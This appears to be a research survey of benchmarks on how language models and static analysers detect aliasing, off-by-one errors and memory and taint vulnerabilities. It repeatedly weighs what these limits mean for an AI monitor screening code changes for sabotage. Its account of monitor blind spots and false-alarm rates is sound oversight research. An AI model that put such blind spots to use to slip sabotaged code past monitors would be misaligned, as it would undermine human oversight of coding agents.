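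However, the result rests on few programs. Zhao and colleagues wrote four blocks for aliasing, and the published scores are all multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests that most models were tested on only 18 programs. The tests also favor following what actually happens when a program runs, while a pointer analysis covers everything that could happen, which partly explains Tai-e's score of zero. A more precise analysis might have cleared some of the programs, but it would have needed more computation.

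The tests also leave out much of what makes aliasing hard in practice. In the tests, a model sees the entire program, is told to look for taint, and can recognize the source and the sink by their names. A monitor has to find the sources and sinks itself, often without seeing the functions that a change calls. Ordinary Java code also has no use-after-free errors like the one in PHP, because Java manages memory automatically.

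Real systems also combine languages. *POLYFLOW* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a Python program receives a web request and passes the text to C code, which calls a function through a pointer. A Python analyser may not recognize where the request comes in, and a C analyser may lose the flow at the pointer. The paper lists 19 features of Python, Java and C that cause such problems. Joern, the analyser the researchers built on, did not support 15 of them. LLMCapLens includes some of the difficult Java features, such as code that selects a method by name at run time, but no flows between languages.

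Researchers can rarely score a pointer analysis exactly on a large program, because nobody knows the program's correct points-to sets. They often judge the analysis by the size of its sets instead, as *Boosting Pointer Analysis With LLM-Enhanced Allocation Function Detection* (2025) does. Smaller sets suggest a more precise analysis, but they don't show whether it has missed an object that a pointer can actually point to.

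### Four kinds of error and a second look

To find out why the models failed, a security expert spent about seven hours reading 200 of their answers. Zhao and colleagues sorted the errors into four types.

- Lack of focus means that the model overlooks a detail, such as whether a condition can be met. GPT-4 Turbo made this error on 13 of the 19 features.
- In what the researchers call reasoning bias, the model sees the detail but draws the wrong conclusion. It may note that a condition is false and still treat the code under it as if it runs.
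- Hallucination or missing knowledge covers plain mistakes about the language, such as counting list positions from 1.
- A "well-intentioned" assumption is an unrequested correction. For example, the model may notice that the code uses two different fields but treat the difference as a typing mistake.

The last type matters most for screening, since a small discrepancy in the code may be what the monitor should report. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) separately reviewed a code-reasoning agent and found three similar kinds of error: wrong assumptions about what code means, failure to consider every case, and unfounded assumptions about libraries.

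The researchers used the error types to write correction prompts for each model. For each new program, a conventional tool such as Joern identifies its features. After the model answers, LLMCapLens prompts it to recheck its answer, with reminders about its usual mistakes with those features. For a list, the prompt includes a reminder that positions start at 0 and change when an entry is added or removed.

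This raised GPT-4 Turbo's true negative rate from 49.66% to 70.95%, while its recall fell from 97.66% to 92.98%. It cleared more harmless programs on 16 of the 19 features, and had already cleared all of them on two of the other three. The tradeoff was less favourable for `while` loops where the number of iterations matters. The true negative rate rose from 17% to 61%, but recall fell from 83% to 72%.

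Some of the improvement may come from asking twice, since a model that usually answers yes has more chances to change a yes to a no. But random changes in its answers can't explain the result, because GPT-4 Turbo withdrew about 42% of its false alarms (net of any new ones) and only 5% of its correct warnings. How much the reminders added is less clear, because the experiment didn't include a plain request to check again. The reminders were also based on mistakes from the same kind of test, so they might help less with other code.

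A smaller experiment used 15 vulnerable programs from a public collection of test cases, and the repaired version of each. When the researchers asked directly about a vulnerability, the model flagged all 15 vulnerable programs but also 14 of the 15 repaired ones. When they asked it to trace the data flow first and included the reminders in the original question, its accuracy was 60%. When the reminders came after its first answer, the model caught 14 vulnerable programs and cleared 12 repaired ones, for an accuracy of 87%.

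Even with the correction prompts, GPT-4 Turbo would raise too many false alarms for routine screening. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, 20 of them flawed, a monitor with the model's original rates would raise about 493 false alarms and 20 correct warnings. The prompts would reduce these to 285 false alarms and 19 correct warnings, and the false discovery rate would fall only from 96% to 94%.

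### Measurements from 2026

All ten models in LLMCapLens are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Newer models do far better on small taint tests. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis* (Miazzo, Alecci and colleagues, 2026) tested models on DroidBench, a set of 190 small Android test cases. The models worked as agents that could search the decompiled code, and a reported flow counted only if it appeared in most runs. Gemini 3 Flash reached an F1 of 0.96, and the smaller open model Qwen3.5-27B reached 0.88. FlowDroid, a conventional taint analyser, reached 0.55 in its default configuration.

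The models did not do especially well on aliasing this time. Gemini had an F1 score of 0.67, and Qwen and FlowDroid each scored 0.50. On arrays and lists, both models scored 1.00 and FlowDroid scored 0.67. The aliasing scores may depend on very few cases, since one correct warning and one false alarm would give an F1 of 0.67. DroidBench is also public and widely used, so the models may have seen it in training.

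Miazzo and colleagues also tried Gemini and FlowDroid on five real apps. Gemini reported 17 flows that FlowDroid had not found, 16 of which were real, but missed several that FlowDroid reported. As in LLMCapLens, the model's findings differed in part from the analyser's.

Calls with several possible targets are still difficult. *Neuro-Symbolic Indirect-Call Analysis under Opaque Pointers* (2026) tested an analyser that works out which functions such calls can reach. Without a language model, the analyser scored an F1 of 0.642 and found no target for 124 calls that had one. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, it resolved 100 of these and its F1 rose to 0.708. With two other models it scored 0.689 and 0.714, so the choice of model mattered little.

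A language model can also write summaries for an analyser to check. Kishor and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 97 summaries of how taint passes through parts of six Go programs. Some described an operation that many methods implement, so together they covered 2,535 methods. A checker based on pointer analysis then tried to prove that no flow was missing, and failed for only 118 methods, about 5%. This low failure rate is weaker evidence that the model can trace taint than it seems, because more than 2,000 methods got the simplest summary, in which every input affects every output and no flow can be missing.

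The descriptions were still useful. Without them, the taint analysis timed out after 30 minutes on three of the six programs. With them, the check and the analysis together took less than four minutes on each program, and the descriptions caused no additional false alarms. The method does not cover implicit flows.

The models do much worse on real C and C++ functions than on small tests. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, to judge vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. The models had to record which names refer to the same memory and where the program frees it. A model makes an alias error when it misses or invents a connection between two names, or marks memory as freed under one name but not the other.

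Three other models then served as judges, looking for mistakes in 3,000 of these records. Alias errors made up between 1% and 5% of the mistakes they listed, depending on the judge. The true share could be higher, because the judges often missed alias errors. When Hu and colleagues planted a few in records about use-after-free flaws, two judges found only 17% of them and the third found half.

False alarms remained the more common error in the final verdicts. Of the 1,468 functions that all six models judged, all six wrongly flagged 103 safe ones and missed 37 with real flaws. An automatic check of the models' recorded reasoning found contradictions and other errors about as often behind correct verdicts as behind wrong ones.

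In a separate test on 64 use-after-free flaws and their repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models used in the PHP audits, flagged 38% of the repaired functions and missed more than four in ten of the real flaws. Overall, 59% of its verdicts were right. The model saw only part of the code surrounding each function, and 28% of its explanations relied on claims about other functions or project conventions that it could not check.

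## Off-by-one errors: tests of loops, bounds and values

To find an off-by-one error, a reviewer has to work out specific values, such as a loop's index on its last pass. Tracing which values can reach which operations, as a reviewer does to follow taint or aliasing, isn't enough, because a correct loop and one that runs once too often usually connect the same variables in the same way.

Models often make errors of this kind when they write code. According to *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), out-of-bounds accesses were the most frequent runtime failure in all the languages studied. Many of the errors a monitor finds will therefore be honest mistakes, so finding one is weak evidence of sabotage. Python stops with an error message when a program reads past the end of a list, but C usually carries on, so the error can go unnoticed for longer.

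### One loop, by hand and by interval

The following loop should set ten cells to zero, but it uses `<=` instead of `<`, the same mistake as in the table-clearing program in the first section.

```c
1  int cells[10];
2  int i = 0;
3  while (i <= 10) {
4      cells[i] = 0;
5      i = i + 1; }
```

`i` is 0 on the first pass and 10 on the eleventh. The condition in line 3 still holds for 10, so line 4 writes past the last cell.

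Interval analysis does this calculation automatically. For each variable at each line, the analyser stores the lowest and highest values the variable can have. It analyses the loop repeatedly, merging the new ranges with the earlier ones, until the ranges stop changing.

| Round | `i` at line 3 | `i` at line 4 | `i` after line 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
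| 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 11 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 1 to 11 |
| 12 | 0 to 11 | 0 to 10 | 1 to 11 |

In round 12 the condition stops `i` from reaching line 4 with the value 11, so further rounds would change nothing. The index in line 4 ranges from 0 to 10, but the array only has positions 0 to 9, so the analyser warns. For the version with `<`, the range is 0 to 9, which proves the write is safe. A loop with a million passes would take too many rounds, so after a few rounds analysers commonly assume that `i` has no upper limit, and then use the loop condition to bring the limit back down.

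A range of 0 to 10 doesn't yet prove that `i` goes out of bounds, because an interval can include values that never occur. For a short loop like this one, the analyser can prove it by analysing each pass separately. It then computes the exact value of `i` on each pass and can confirm that the loop condition holds through the eleventh. On that pass `i` is exactly 10, which is outside the array, so the bad write happens whenever the program runs.

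The next program is correct, but interval analysis gives a false alarm.

```c
1  int cells[10];
2  int n = read_number();
3  if (n < 1 || n > 10) return 0;
4  for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) cells[n - 1 - i] = 0;
```

Line 4 clears the first `n` cells, from last to first. If `n` is 4, the index is 3, 2, 1 and then 0. The index can't become negative, because `i` is always smaller than `n`. But the analyser stores only that `n` is between 1 and 10 and `i` is between 0 and 9. It combines the smallest `n` with the largest `i`, gets a lowest index of 1 − 1 − 9 = −9, and warns. Methods that use more computation also record relations between variables, such as `i < n`, and would not warn here.

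Some off-by-one errors keep the index within the array's bounds. If line 3 of the first program read `i < 9`, the index would stay between 0 and 8 and the analyser would report nothing, but the last cell would keep its old value. A reviewer has to know that the program should clear all ten cells to recognize this as an error. The task description may include that requirement, so a monitor that has the description could catch an error that a bounds check would miss.

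### Right output, wrong steps

*CoRE*, a benchmark by Gao, Peng and colleagues, tests whether models can work out values during a program's run. It uses 60 short Python problems, with an average of 4.3 solutions per problem that give the same results but are written differently. Eight models predicted what the programs return for given inputs and answered 243 questions about intermediate values. In one example, a program adds up numbers and leaves the inner loop when it meets −1, and the model must give the running total at that point.

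The questions fall into four overlapping groups, and the average question belongs to 2.2 of them. Arithmetic questions involve calculations with several operators, and logic questions involve compound or nested conditions. State questions involve variables that change many times, and boundary questions involve turning points, such as the last pass of a loop. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across the eight models.

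| Instructions to the model | Arithmetic | Logic | State | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 44 | 45 | 46 | 47 |
| Reason step by step | 67 | 66 | 68 | 69 |
| Write out a trace of the run | 68 | 64 | 67 | 68 |

Gao and colleagues describe boundaries as a weak spot, but boundary questions had the highest average score under two of the three sets of instructions. The differences are under five points, so the results don't show that boundary questions are harder or easier than the other questions. The best score on boundary questions was only 81%.

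When GPT-5 answered directly, it predicted every output of every version correctly for 85% of the problems but got only 19% of the intermediate questions right. Gao and colleagues use the term "superficial execution" for reaching the right final answer while getting the steps wrong. This can happen because a reader can often guess a program's result from its purpose. Someone who recognizes the ten-cell loop as code for clearing an array can predict ten zeros without working out the last index. A reviewer who reads code this way will miss an off-by-one error, because the guess describes what the code should do.

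The 19% figure probably exaggerates the problem. When told to reason step by step, GPT-5 answered 65% of the intermediate questions correctly. The older Claude 3.7 showed the opposite pattern when it answered directly, getting 62% of the intermediate questions right but only 12% of the problems. Claude 3.7 probably doesn't follow values three times as well as GPT-5, so the wording or the answer format may have affected the direct scores. Even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5's 65% on the intermediate questions is well below the 97% of program versions whose outputs it predicted correctly. But the language models that wrote the questions were told to pick the steps most likely to cause errors, so the questions are harder than ones about typical steps.

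The models generally did best on code from their own family. OpenAI's models, for instance, scored 98% on solutions by other OpenAI models. A monitor may therefore read a coding agent's work somewhat better if both come from the same company, and its score on one style of code may not predict its score on another.

The pilot experiment in *Trusting the Tool* gives a more favourable picture of how models handle values. It found no errors in a DeepSeek model's 337 claims about program structure, and it also had the model predict outputs for 135 Python tasks from two public test sets. With step-by-step reasoning, the model got 98% right on one set and 100% on the other, compared with 88% and 89% when it answered directly. The researchers also checked the claims in its reasoning about values in a particular run. On the first set, 3.0% of 234 claims were wrong, and on the second, 0.4% of 686.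 The mistakes included miscounted lengths and loop passes, and several occurred in reasoning that still reached the right output.

Those percentages amount to about ten errors. If the claims about structure had been wrong equally often, one would expect three or four errors among the 337, so finding none is suggestive but not conclusive. The pilot also counted only claims the model made, so it could not reveal connections the model never mentioned. CoRe, the dependency benchmark, tested specific connections and found many mistakes.

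A low error rate adds up over a long calculation. If each claim had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a chain of 20 claims would be free of errors only 54% of the time, compared with 92% if the chance were 0.4%. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) lists miscounted lengths and wrong judgements about whether a loop continues as frequent sources of off-by-one errors in models' reasoning.

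### Loops from real projects

Code in real projects is harder to follow than these short programs. Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, introduced RE2-Bench, a set of 1,200 Python problems from older benchmarks and real projects. They used nine measures, such as nesting and calls to other classes, to divide the problems into a simpler half and a more complex half. All the problems from older benchmarks fell into the simpler half.

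In the loop test, a model receives a function, the code that the function calls and an input. The model has to fill in the values of each loop variable and of the collection the loop goes through. Liu and colleagues tested five models, each in a version with more reasoning and one with less or none. The table gives the average percentage of problems that the models got completely right.

| What the model predicts | Simpler code | More complex code |
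|---|---|---|
| Final output | 72.3 | 36.1 |
| Which branches run | 71.5 | 22.9 |
| Values in loops | 41.1 | 20.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on loops, with 54% on simpler code and 26% on more complex code. More reasoning raised the loop scores by about six points on average. On complex code, the models scored almost as low on branches as on loops, partly because a single wrong branch makes the whole answer wrong. With credit for partly correct answers, they scored 49% on branches and 25% on loops.

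In one of the failures, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an off-by-one error itself while tracing a function from the algebra library SymPy. It correctly worked out that a loop runs once, but it gave the loop counter the value 1, when the counter starts at 2. As a result, it kept a list entry that the code drops, and predicted an error message where the real program returns a result. A monitor that made the same mistake could flag correct code or accept a faulty index.

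The scores may still understate how well a reviewer could check such code, because the models had to reproduce entire objects in a fixed format. An answer with the number 0 instead of the text "0" counted as wrong. A reviewer may need only the first and last values of an index to find an off-by-one error.

Much of the difficulty seems to come from loops rather than comparisons themselves. *A Systematic Approach for Assessing Large Language Models' Test Case Generation Capability* (2025) asked models to write inputs that test a program. The models were fairly good at choosing values on either side of a simple condition such as `x > 5`, but had high error rates on every kind of loop. Loops were also the most common difficulty in the generated taint tests.

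### Asking for the error itself

Most of this evidence is indirect, because the models were predicting values rather than looking for bugs. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested bug-finding directly in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*. They automatically inserted single-line faults into Python and Java programs of at least 50 lines. Each of ten models received a faulty program with a description of what the program should do, and had to name the faulty line. The off-by-one faults changed the range of a loop. The table shows the percentage of faults located in the Python programs.

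| Fault | Lowest model | Average | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return in the wrong place | 9 | 29 | 59 |
| Off-by-one | 16 | 27 | 45 |
| Wrong arithmetic operator | 12 | 26 | 37 |
| Wrong logical operator | 12 | 23 | 36 |

Off-by-one faults were about as hard to locate as the other kinds. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored highest, locating 45% of them. It located 83% of those in Java, but all the Java scores for this fault are multiples of 1/24, which suggests there were only about 24 cases.

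The task was easier than a monitor's in one respect, since the models knew that the program contained an error. Haroon and colleagues also left out any fault that none of the ten models could locate, which raises the percentages, because they assumed the description was too vague. But a monitor can send a change back without giving the exact line. The results don't show how often the models would raise a false alarm, because every program had a fault.

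Models can raise false alarms about integer overflow, an error in values that occurs when the result of a calculation is too large for the memory reserved for it. *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested a system of several model-based reviewers and a verifier on small programs from the Juliet collection. The system found all 132 flaws, of 14 kinds, but for integer overflow it also flagged 90% of the harmless programs. One of these programs rejected any size above a maximum before the calculation, but the reviewers still called the calculation dangerous. Interval analysis would use that check to narrow the range of possible sizes, and could then prove that the result fits.

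The system probably achieved perfect recall because the Juliet programs are so simple. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025), models had to identify the vulnerable lines, and GPT-4o found only one to five of ten integer overflows, depending on the set-up. Ten cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

*CASTLE* (Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with conventional tools on 250 small C programs. Of these, 150 contained flaws, which were of 25 kinds, including integer overflows and out-of-bounds reads and writes. Two of the tools, ESBMC and CBMC, are bounded model checkers, which follow a program through a limited number of loop passes and search for values that break a rule. They can therefore support a warning with an example, such as `i` = 10.

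| Reviewer | Flaws found (%) | Harmless programs cleared (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 90 | 41 |
| GPT o3-mini | 78 | 60 |
| ESBMC | 35 | 91 |
| CodeQL | 29 | 79 |
| CBMC | 12 | 100 |

These totals cover all 25 kinds of flaw, including some that model checkers don't look for, such as hard-coded passwords. The checkers' low recall is therefore weak evidence of how well they find off-by-one errors. The prompt may have contributed to the language models' false alarms, because it promised five points for every real flaw and took away only one for a false alarm.

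The programs averaged 42 lines. In a preliminary trial, Dubniczky and colleagues joined several harmless ones into a file of more than 400 lines, and the models tended to report flaws that weren't there. When a long file did contain a flaw, most of the models could not reliably find it.

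## Real projects: 265 known vulnerabilities and eleven detection tools

The C programs in CASTLE were short, and RE2-Bench gave the models every function they needed to read. In a real project, a reviewer has to find the relevant functions among hundreds of thousands of lines and work out what the project's own functions do. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) tested eleven tools under these conditions. It measured their recall on 265 known vulnerabilities, then ran them on 24 current projects to see how many warnings were false.

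### The tools

Two of the tools are general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Neither had internet access. Four are static analysers: CodeQL; Semgrep, which matches patterns in code; SpotBugs, which examines compiled Java; and the Clang Static Analyzer, which follows possible paths through C and C++ programs. The other five are specialised detectors that give a language model a limited role in a fixed procedure.

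- RepoAudit starts from preset places in the code, has a model describe the paths that lead from them, and applies fixed rules to the descriptions.
- KNighter has a model turn past bug fixes into new checks for the Clang Static Analyzer.
- IRIS has a model label a project's functions as sources or sinks, passes the labels to CodeQL, and has the model review the results.
- LLMDFA also has a model pick sources and sinks, but explores every path between them.
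- INFERROI has a model decide which statements acquire or release a resource, then searches for paths on which the release is missing.

Li and colleagues ran each specialised detector with the model from its original paper and again with GPT-5.4. The figures below are for GPT-5.4 unless stated otherwise.

### What each kind of flaw demands

The 110 flaws in C and C++ are memory leaks, use-after-free errors and null pointer dereferences (where a program follows a pointer that refers to nothing). A short invented function shows what a reviewer must know to judge them.

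```c
1  char *load(int size) {
2      char *data = buffer_new(size);
3      if (data == NULL) return NULL;
4      if (!read_into(data, size)) return NULL;
5      return data; }
```

Suppose `buffer_new` allocates memory and returns `NULL` if none is left. The code that holds the memory must eventually release it or pass it to other code that will. This responsibility is called ownership. The function that calls `buffer_new` has three exits. In line 3, there is nothing to release. In line 5, the function returns the memory to its caller, which then owns it. In line 4, the read has failed, and the function returns without releasing the memory or passing it on, so the memory leaks.

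To find the leak, a reviewer has to check every exit separately and know that `buffer_new` allocates memory. The reviewer also has to know whether `read_into` releases that memory when it fails, because line 4 is correct if it does. The five lines don't show this, but an API specification would, because it states what a library or project function does, for example that it allocates memory or takes over ownership.

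Without the check on line 3, `read_into` might receive `NULL` and try to write there. To find a null pointer flaw like this, the reviewer has to know that `buffer_new` can return `NULL` and then look for a check before the pointer is first used.

To identify a use-after-free bug, the reviewer has to find all the aliases for a piece of memory, often in different functions, and show that the code can use the memory through one alias after freeing it through another.

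Four of the five kinds of Java flaw, totaling 105 cases, are taint problems with different sinks. The sink opens a file in path traversal, runs a system command in command injection, runs program code in code injection, and writes to a web page in cross-site scripting. The other 50 cases are resource leaks, where a program opens a file or connection and doesn't close it. Java leaves the closing to the program, so a reviewer has to check the exits, including those caused by errors, much as in the C example.

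### How much the tools found

A tool gets credit for a flaw if it reports the vulnerable place. The table shows recall in percent. The last column gives the best specialised detector for each kind.

| Kind of flaw | Cases | Codex | Claude Code | CodeQL | Best specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak | 50 | 68 | 80 | 6 | 0 |
| Use after free | 25 | 40 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Null pointer | 35 | 63 | 46 | 34 | 6 (RepoAudit) |
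| Path traversal | 49 | 76 | 90 | 33 | 47 (IRIS) |
| Command injection | 11 | 18 | 45 | 0 | 9 (IRIS) |
| Cross-site scripting | 28 | 50 | 64 | 4 | 18 (IRIS) |
| Code injection | 17 | 41 | 88 | 0 | 24 (IRIS) |
| Resource leak | 50 | 78 | 90 | 10 | 66 (INFERROI) |

In C and C++, Codex found 66 flaws and Claude Code found 65. In Java, Codex found 63.87% of the flaws and Claude Code found 81.94%, compared with 14.19% for CodeQL and 14.84% for SpotBugs.

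Use after free was the hardest of the C and C++ flaws for both agents, although much older models had done very well on simple aliasing tests. In a real project, an agent must also find the names and the order of events across the code, which could explain the difference. But the estimates are rough because there were only 25 cases. Codex found ten of them, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59%. Each kind of flaw also came from only three C or C++ projects, so a low score may partly reflect those projects.

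The analysers' scores depend on the rules the researchers chose. Li and colleagues used 48 of CodeQL's standard rules, 59 of Semgrep's, 21 SpotBugs patterns and 12 Clang checkers, all selected to match the eight kinds of flaw. An experienced user could add rules for a particular project and would probably find more flaws. But the CodeQL rules that Sajadi and colleagues examined also missed most known flaws, so low recall isn't limited to this selection. The agents' instructions named the kind of weakness to look for, which a monitor screening for sabotage isn't told.

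Most of the flaws that the analysers detected were also reported by at least one model-based tool. CodeQL's largest contribution was at most three path traversal flaws that no model-based tool reported. An analyser's total recall doesn't measure how much it adds to a model, which is the central question in the dispute over Codex Security, discussed later.

RepoAudit found two of the C and C++ flaws, while Codex found 66 with the same model, so most of the gap must come from the procedure around the model. IRIS found fewer flaws with a stronger model, dropping from 43 of 105 with GPT-4 to 33 with GPT-5.4, though a larger share of its warnings was correct. KNighter found no flaws, but its checks came from 18 bug fixes in its original study and shouldn't be expected to cover other projects' functions.

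### Functions the reviewer doesn't recognise

Li and colleagues traced most of the agents' misses in C and C++ to two causes. Either the tool didn't recognise what a relevant function does, or it recognised this but never examined the place where the flaw was. These causes account for 40 of Codex's 44 misses, 40 of Claude Code's 45 and all 108 of RepoAudit's. Several of the agents' remaining misses came from complicated control flow.

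One of the published examples is a memory leak in Linux. A function calls `nlmsg_new` to allocate memory for a network message, and on one branch it returns without freeing that memory. The error is much like line 4 of the invented program. Codex and Claude Code searched the source file, which has more than 17,000 lines, for functions that might allocate memory, but they did not identify `nlmsg_new` as one. Neither agent therefore had a reason to check the exits after the call.

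In another case Claude Code recognised the allocation but still missed the leak. The code, from the image program ImageMagick, allocates memory for compressed pixels. Fifteen lines later the function can return early, and the statement that releases the memory comes 46 lines after that. Claude Code saw the release and judged the function safe, but an early return skips it. CoRe measured the same kind of mistake about control flow when it found that early exits made the models' lists less complete. A reviewer who only checks that each allocation has a matching release further down will miss such leaks.

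To test the first cause, the researchers gave four tools a list of each project's own allocation and release functions and repeated the search for the 50 memory leaks with everything else unchanged.

| Tool | Recall without the list (%) | Recall with the list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 68 | 90 |
| Claude Code | 80 | 96 |
| CodeQL | 6 | 56 |
| RepoAudit | 0 | 48 |

This experiment provides the study's strongest evidence about why tools miss flaws, because it changes one thing and measures the effect. Claude Code went from ten misses to two. CodeQL improved most in absolute terms, which suggests that its low recall on leaks came more from missing information about the projects than from an inability to follow paths.

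The list may help an agent both by stating what the functions do and by supplying names to search for. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. A monitor that is already given the changed lines would benefit more from the descriptions than from the names, so its gain could be smaller. The published comparison also covers only recall, and a tool given more allocation functions has more places to raise a false alarm.

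Even with the list, CodeQL still missed 22 of the leaks. Its standard rules mostly follow memory that belongs to a local variable. When a function stores the pointer in a field of a larger object, the rules treat the memory as owned by another part of the program and stop checking it. This avoids many false alarms but misses leaks where the larger object is itself not cleaned up after an error. RepoAudit missed 26, mainly because the model's descriptions of paths were incomplete or in a form that the next step couldn't read.

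A language model could write such a list, but the results of the specialised detectors show how this can go wrong. LLMDFA has a model infer sources and sinks from a few examples, and the model tended to name functions resembling the examples instead of the ones the project uses. This caused nearly all of LLMDFA's misses. IRIS goes through every function that a project defines or imports, which worked better, but it labelled `Map.put()`, an ordinary Java operation that stores a value in a table, as a dangerous sink, causing many false alarms. A check on the model's descriptions, like the one Kishor and colleagues built for taint summaries, could catch omissions, though theirs wouldn't flag descriptions that are too broad.

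### Large files and long paths

In both C/C++ and Java, the flaws that the agents missed tended to be in larger files than the ones they found. File size made little difference for the two specialised detectors, IRIS and INFERROI. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the agents search and read source files directly, whereas the specialised detectors first use conventional analysis to reduce the code to a graph or a set of flows.

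The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of file size. A file of 17,000 lines probably also has more project-specific functions and more conditions than a short one, and CoRe found that conditions were associated with larger drops in accuracy than length was. A monitor that receives a change doesn't have to find the changed lines in the file, but it may still have to find the functions those lines call.

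A vulnerability can also be hard to find because the data passes through many steps, even if each file is short. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups 172 published vulnerabilities by the number of steps between where outside data enters and the operation where it does harm. Agents received the published description of each flaw and had to locate both places to within five lines. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B located both for 7 of 110 flaws with at most seven steps, 1 of 31 with eight, and none of 31 with nine or more. Three stronger open models in three different agent programs located between 2 and 7 of the 31 flaws in the last group.

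These numbers are too small to show how steeply performance falls with distance, and a five-line tolerance is strict. But the agents had been told what the flaw was, so their low scores reflect difficulty tracing code in a large repository more than difficulty recognising danger. The results also depended on the agent program. DeepSeek-V4-Flash located seven flaws when run in one program and three when run in another.

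Agents miss many known flaws even when they search the right file. *REVELIO* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 100 C and C++ projects, each with one known memory error, and told the agents which file contained it. Claude Code, mostly with Opus 4.7, found 53% of the errors, and Codex with GPT-5.5 found 39%. These rates are no higher than those in the larger study, where agents had to search whole projects. But *REVELIO* set a harder standard, because an agent had to produce an input that made the running program fail. Some of the misses may be flaws that an agent suspected but could not demonstrate.

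Their own tool, REVELIO, found 69% of the vulnerabilities with cheaper models. One model goes through the code several times from different angles and lists every suspicion, then a second model tries to confirm the most likely ones by running the program. In a smaller test with Sonnet 4.6 throughout, recall was 60% with a bare request and stayed there when the instructions described this procedure. It rose to 80% when the software enforced the steps. This complicates Li and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from RepoAudit and similar tools, that rigid procedures hold strong models back. The code that a procedure makes the model examine seems to matter more than whether the procedure is fixed, since RepoAudit restricts the search to a few known functions while REVELIO makes the model look at every function.

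### Could the models have known the flaws already?

All 265 flaws were public, and so were most of their fixes, so data leakage may have raised the agents' scores. Li and colleagues looked through the agents' sessions and found no sign that they relied on a vulnerability record or a published fix. But something a model has read can lead it to the right place without the model mentioning it. Leakage could also widen the gap between agents and analysers, because CodeQL applies rules and can't recall particular bugs.

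Two other experiments suggest that memory isn't the main explanation. Hou and colleagues turned off web search and repeated their test on ten flaws that became public only after all the models they used had been released. The results were consistent with the first set, though ten flaws are too few to rule out a moderate effect of memory.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) uses new flaws inserted into real open-source projects rather than published ones, and keeps 150 of its 250 tasks private. The agents got a description of the system and the threats it faces, but no hint about the flaw or how many places it affected. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67% of its attempts, on the private tasks as well as the public ones, and GPT-6 Astra in 64%.

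To succeed, an agent had to repair the flaw everywhere and leave the program working. In some failed attempts, the agent may have found the flaw but botched the repair, so the score doesn't measure recall, the share of flaws found. It does show that current agents can find many flaws that nobody has written about. The similar scores on public and private tasks add little evidence for this, because the public tasks were also new when the agents took the test.

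### False alarms on live projects

For the second part of the study, Li and colleagues ran the tools on recent versions of 24 projects or parts of projects, including ImageMagick, the text editor Vim and several parts of Linux. Nobody knows how many flaws these contain, so recall could not be calculated. The researchers checked up to 300 warnings per tool and project, 6,442 in all, and found that 5,896 (92%) were false. The table gives the average number of warnings per project and the false discovery rate.

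| Tool | C/C++ warnings | False (%) | Java warnings | False (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2.4 | 9 | 1.5 | 32 |
| Claude Code | 6.0 | 74 | 5.1 | 82 |
| CodeQL | 753 | 86 | 6.7 | 77 |
| Semgrep | 4.4 | 100 | 27 | 93 |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 38 | 86 | – | – |
| SpotBugs | – | – | 67 | 86 |
| RepoAudit | 50 | 95 | – | – |
| KNighter | 30 | 96 | – | – |
| IRIS | – | – | 22 | 79 |
| LLMDFA | – | – | 1.7 | 100 |
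| INFERROI | – | – | 356 | 96 |

CodeQL's average for C and C++ comes almost entirely from one project, the multimedia library GPAC, where it raised 6,345 warnings about null pointers. In 4,827 of these places, the project's functions are guaranteed never to return `NULL`, so the callers don't check for it. CodeQL has no record of that guarantee. An API specification would help here too, this time by preventing false alarms.

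Codex stands out because 35 of its 44 warnings across all 24 projects were real. Claude Code raised 131 warnings, of which 28 were real, and 11 of those 28 came from GPAC. Codex's low rate of false warnings doesn't show that it found most of the flaws. Linux's network drivers have 3.9 million lines, or about 39 million tokens at ten tokens a line. Codex never read more than 6 million tokens on any project, including text it read more than once, so it could have read only a small part of the drivers. It reported three flaws there.

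The rate may not carry over to other settings either. In the test by Hou and colleagues, 60% of the flaws Codex reported did not hold up, compared with 49% for Claude Code. The models were newer, and the agents had to back each claim with a working input, so the two sets of rates measure somewhat different things. Still, the order of the agents is reversed, and a developer who chose Codex for its 9% rate could get more false reports than expected.

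### Codex as the judge

These figures may be biased because the researchers used Codex to decide which warnings were real, including its own. A model judging its own finding may repeat the reasoning that led to it. It may also reject another tool's warning because it can't follow the flow that the warning describes.

To check Codex's labels, people examined up to five warnings labelled real and up to five labelled false for each tool on each project. They agreed with Codex on 94% of the 621 warnings. When Codex was itself the detector, it never had more than five warnings with the same label on a project, so this sampling plan would have covered all 44 of its warnings. That greatly reduces the concern that Codex was approving its own warnings, though people who review an existing verdict may accept it too easily.

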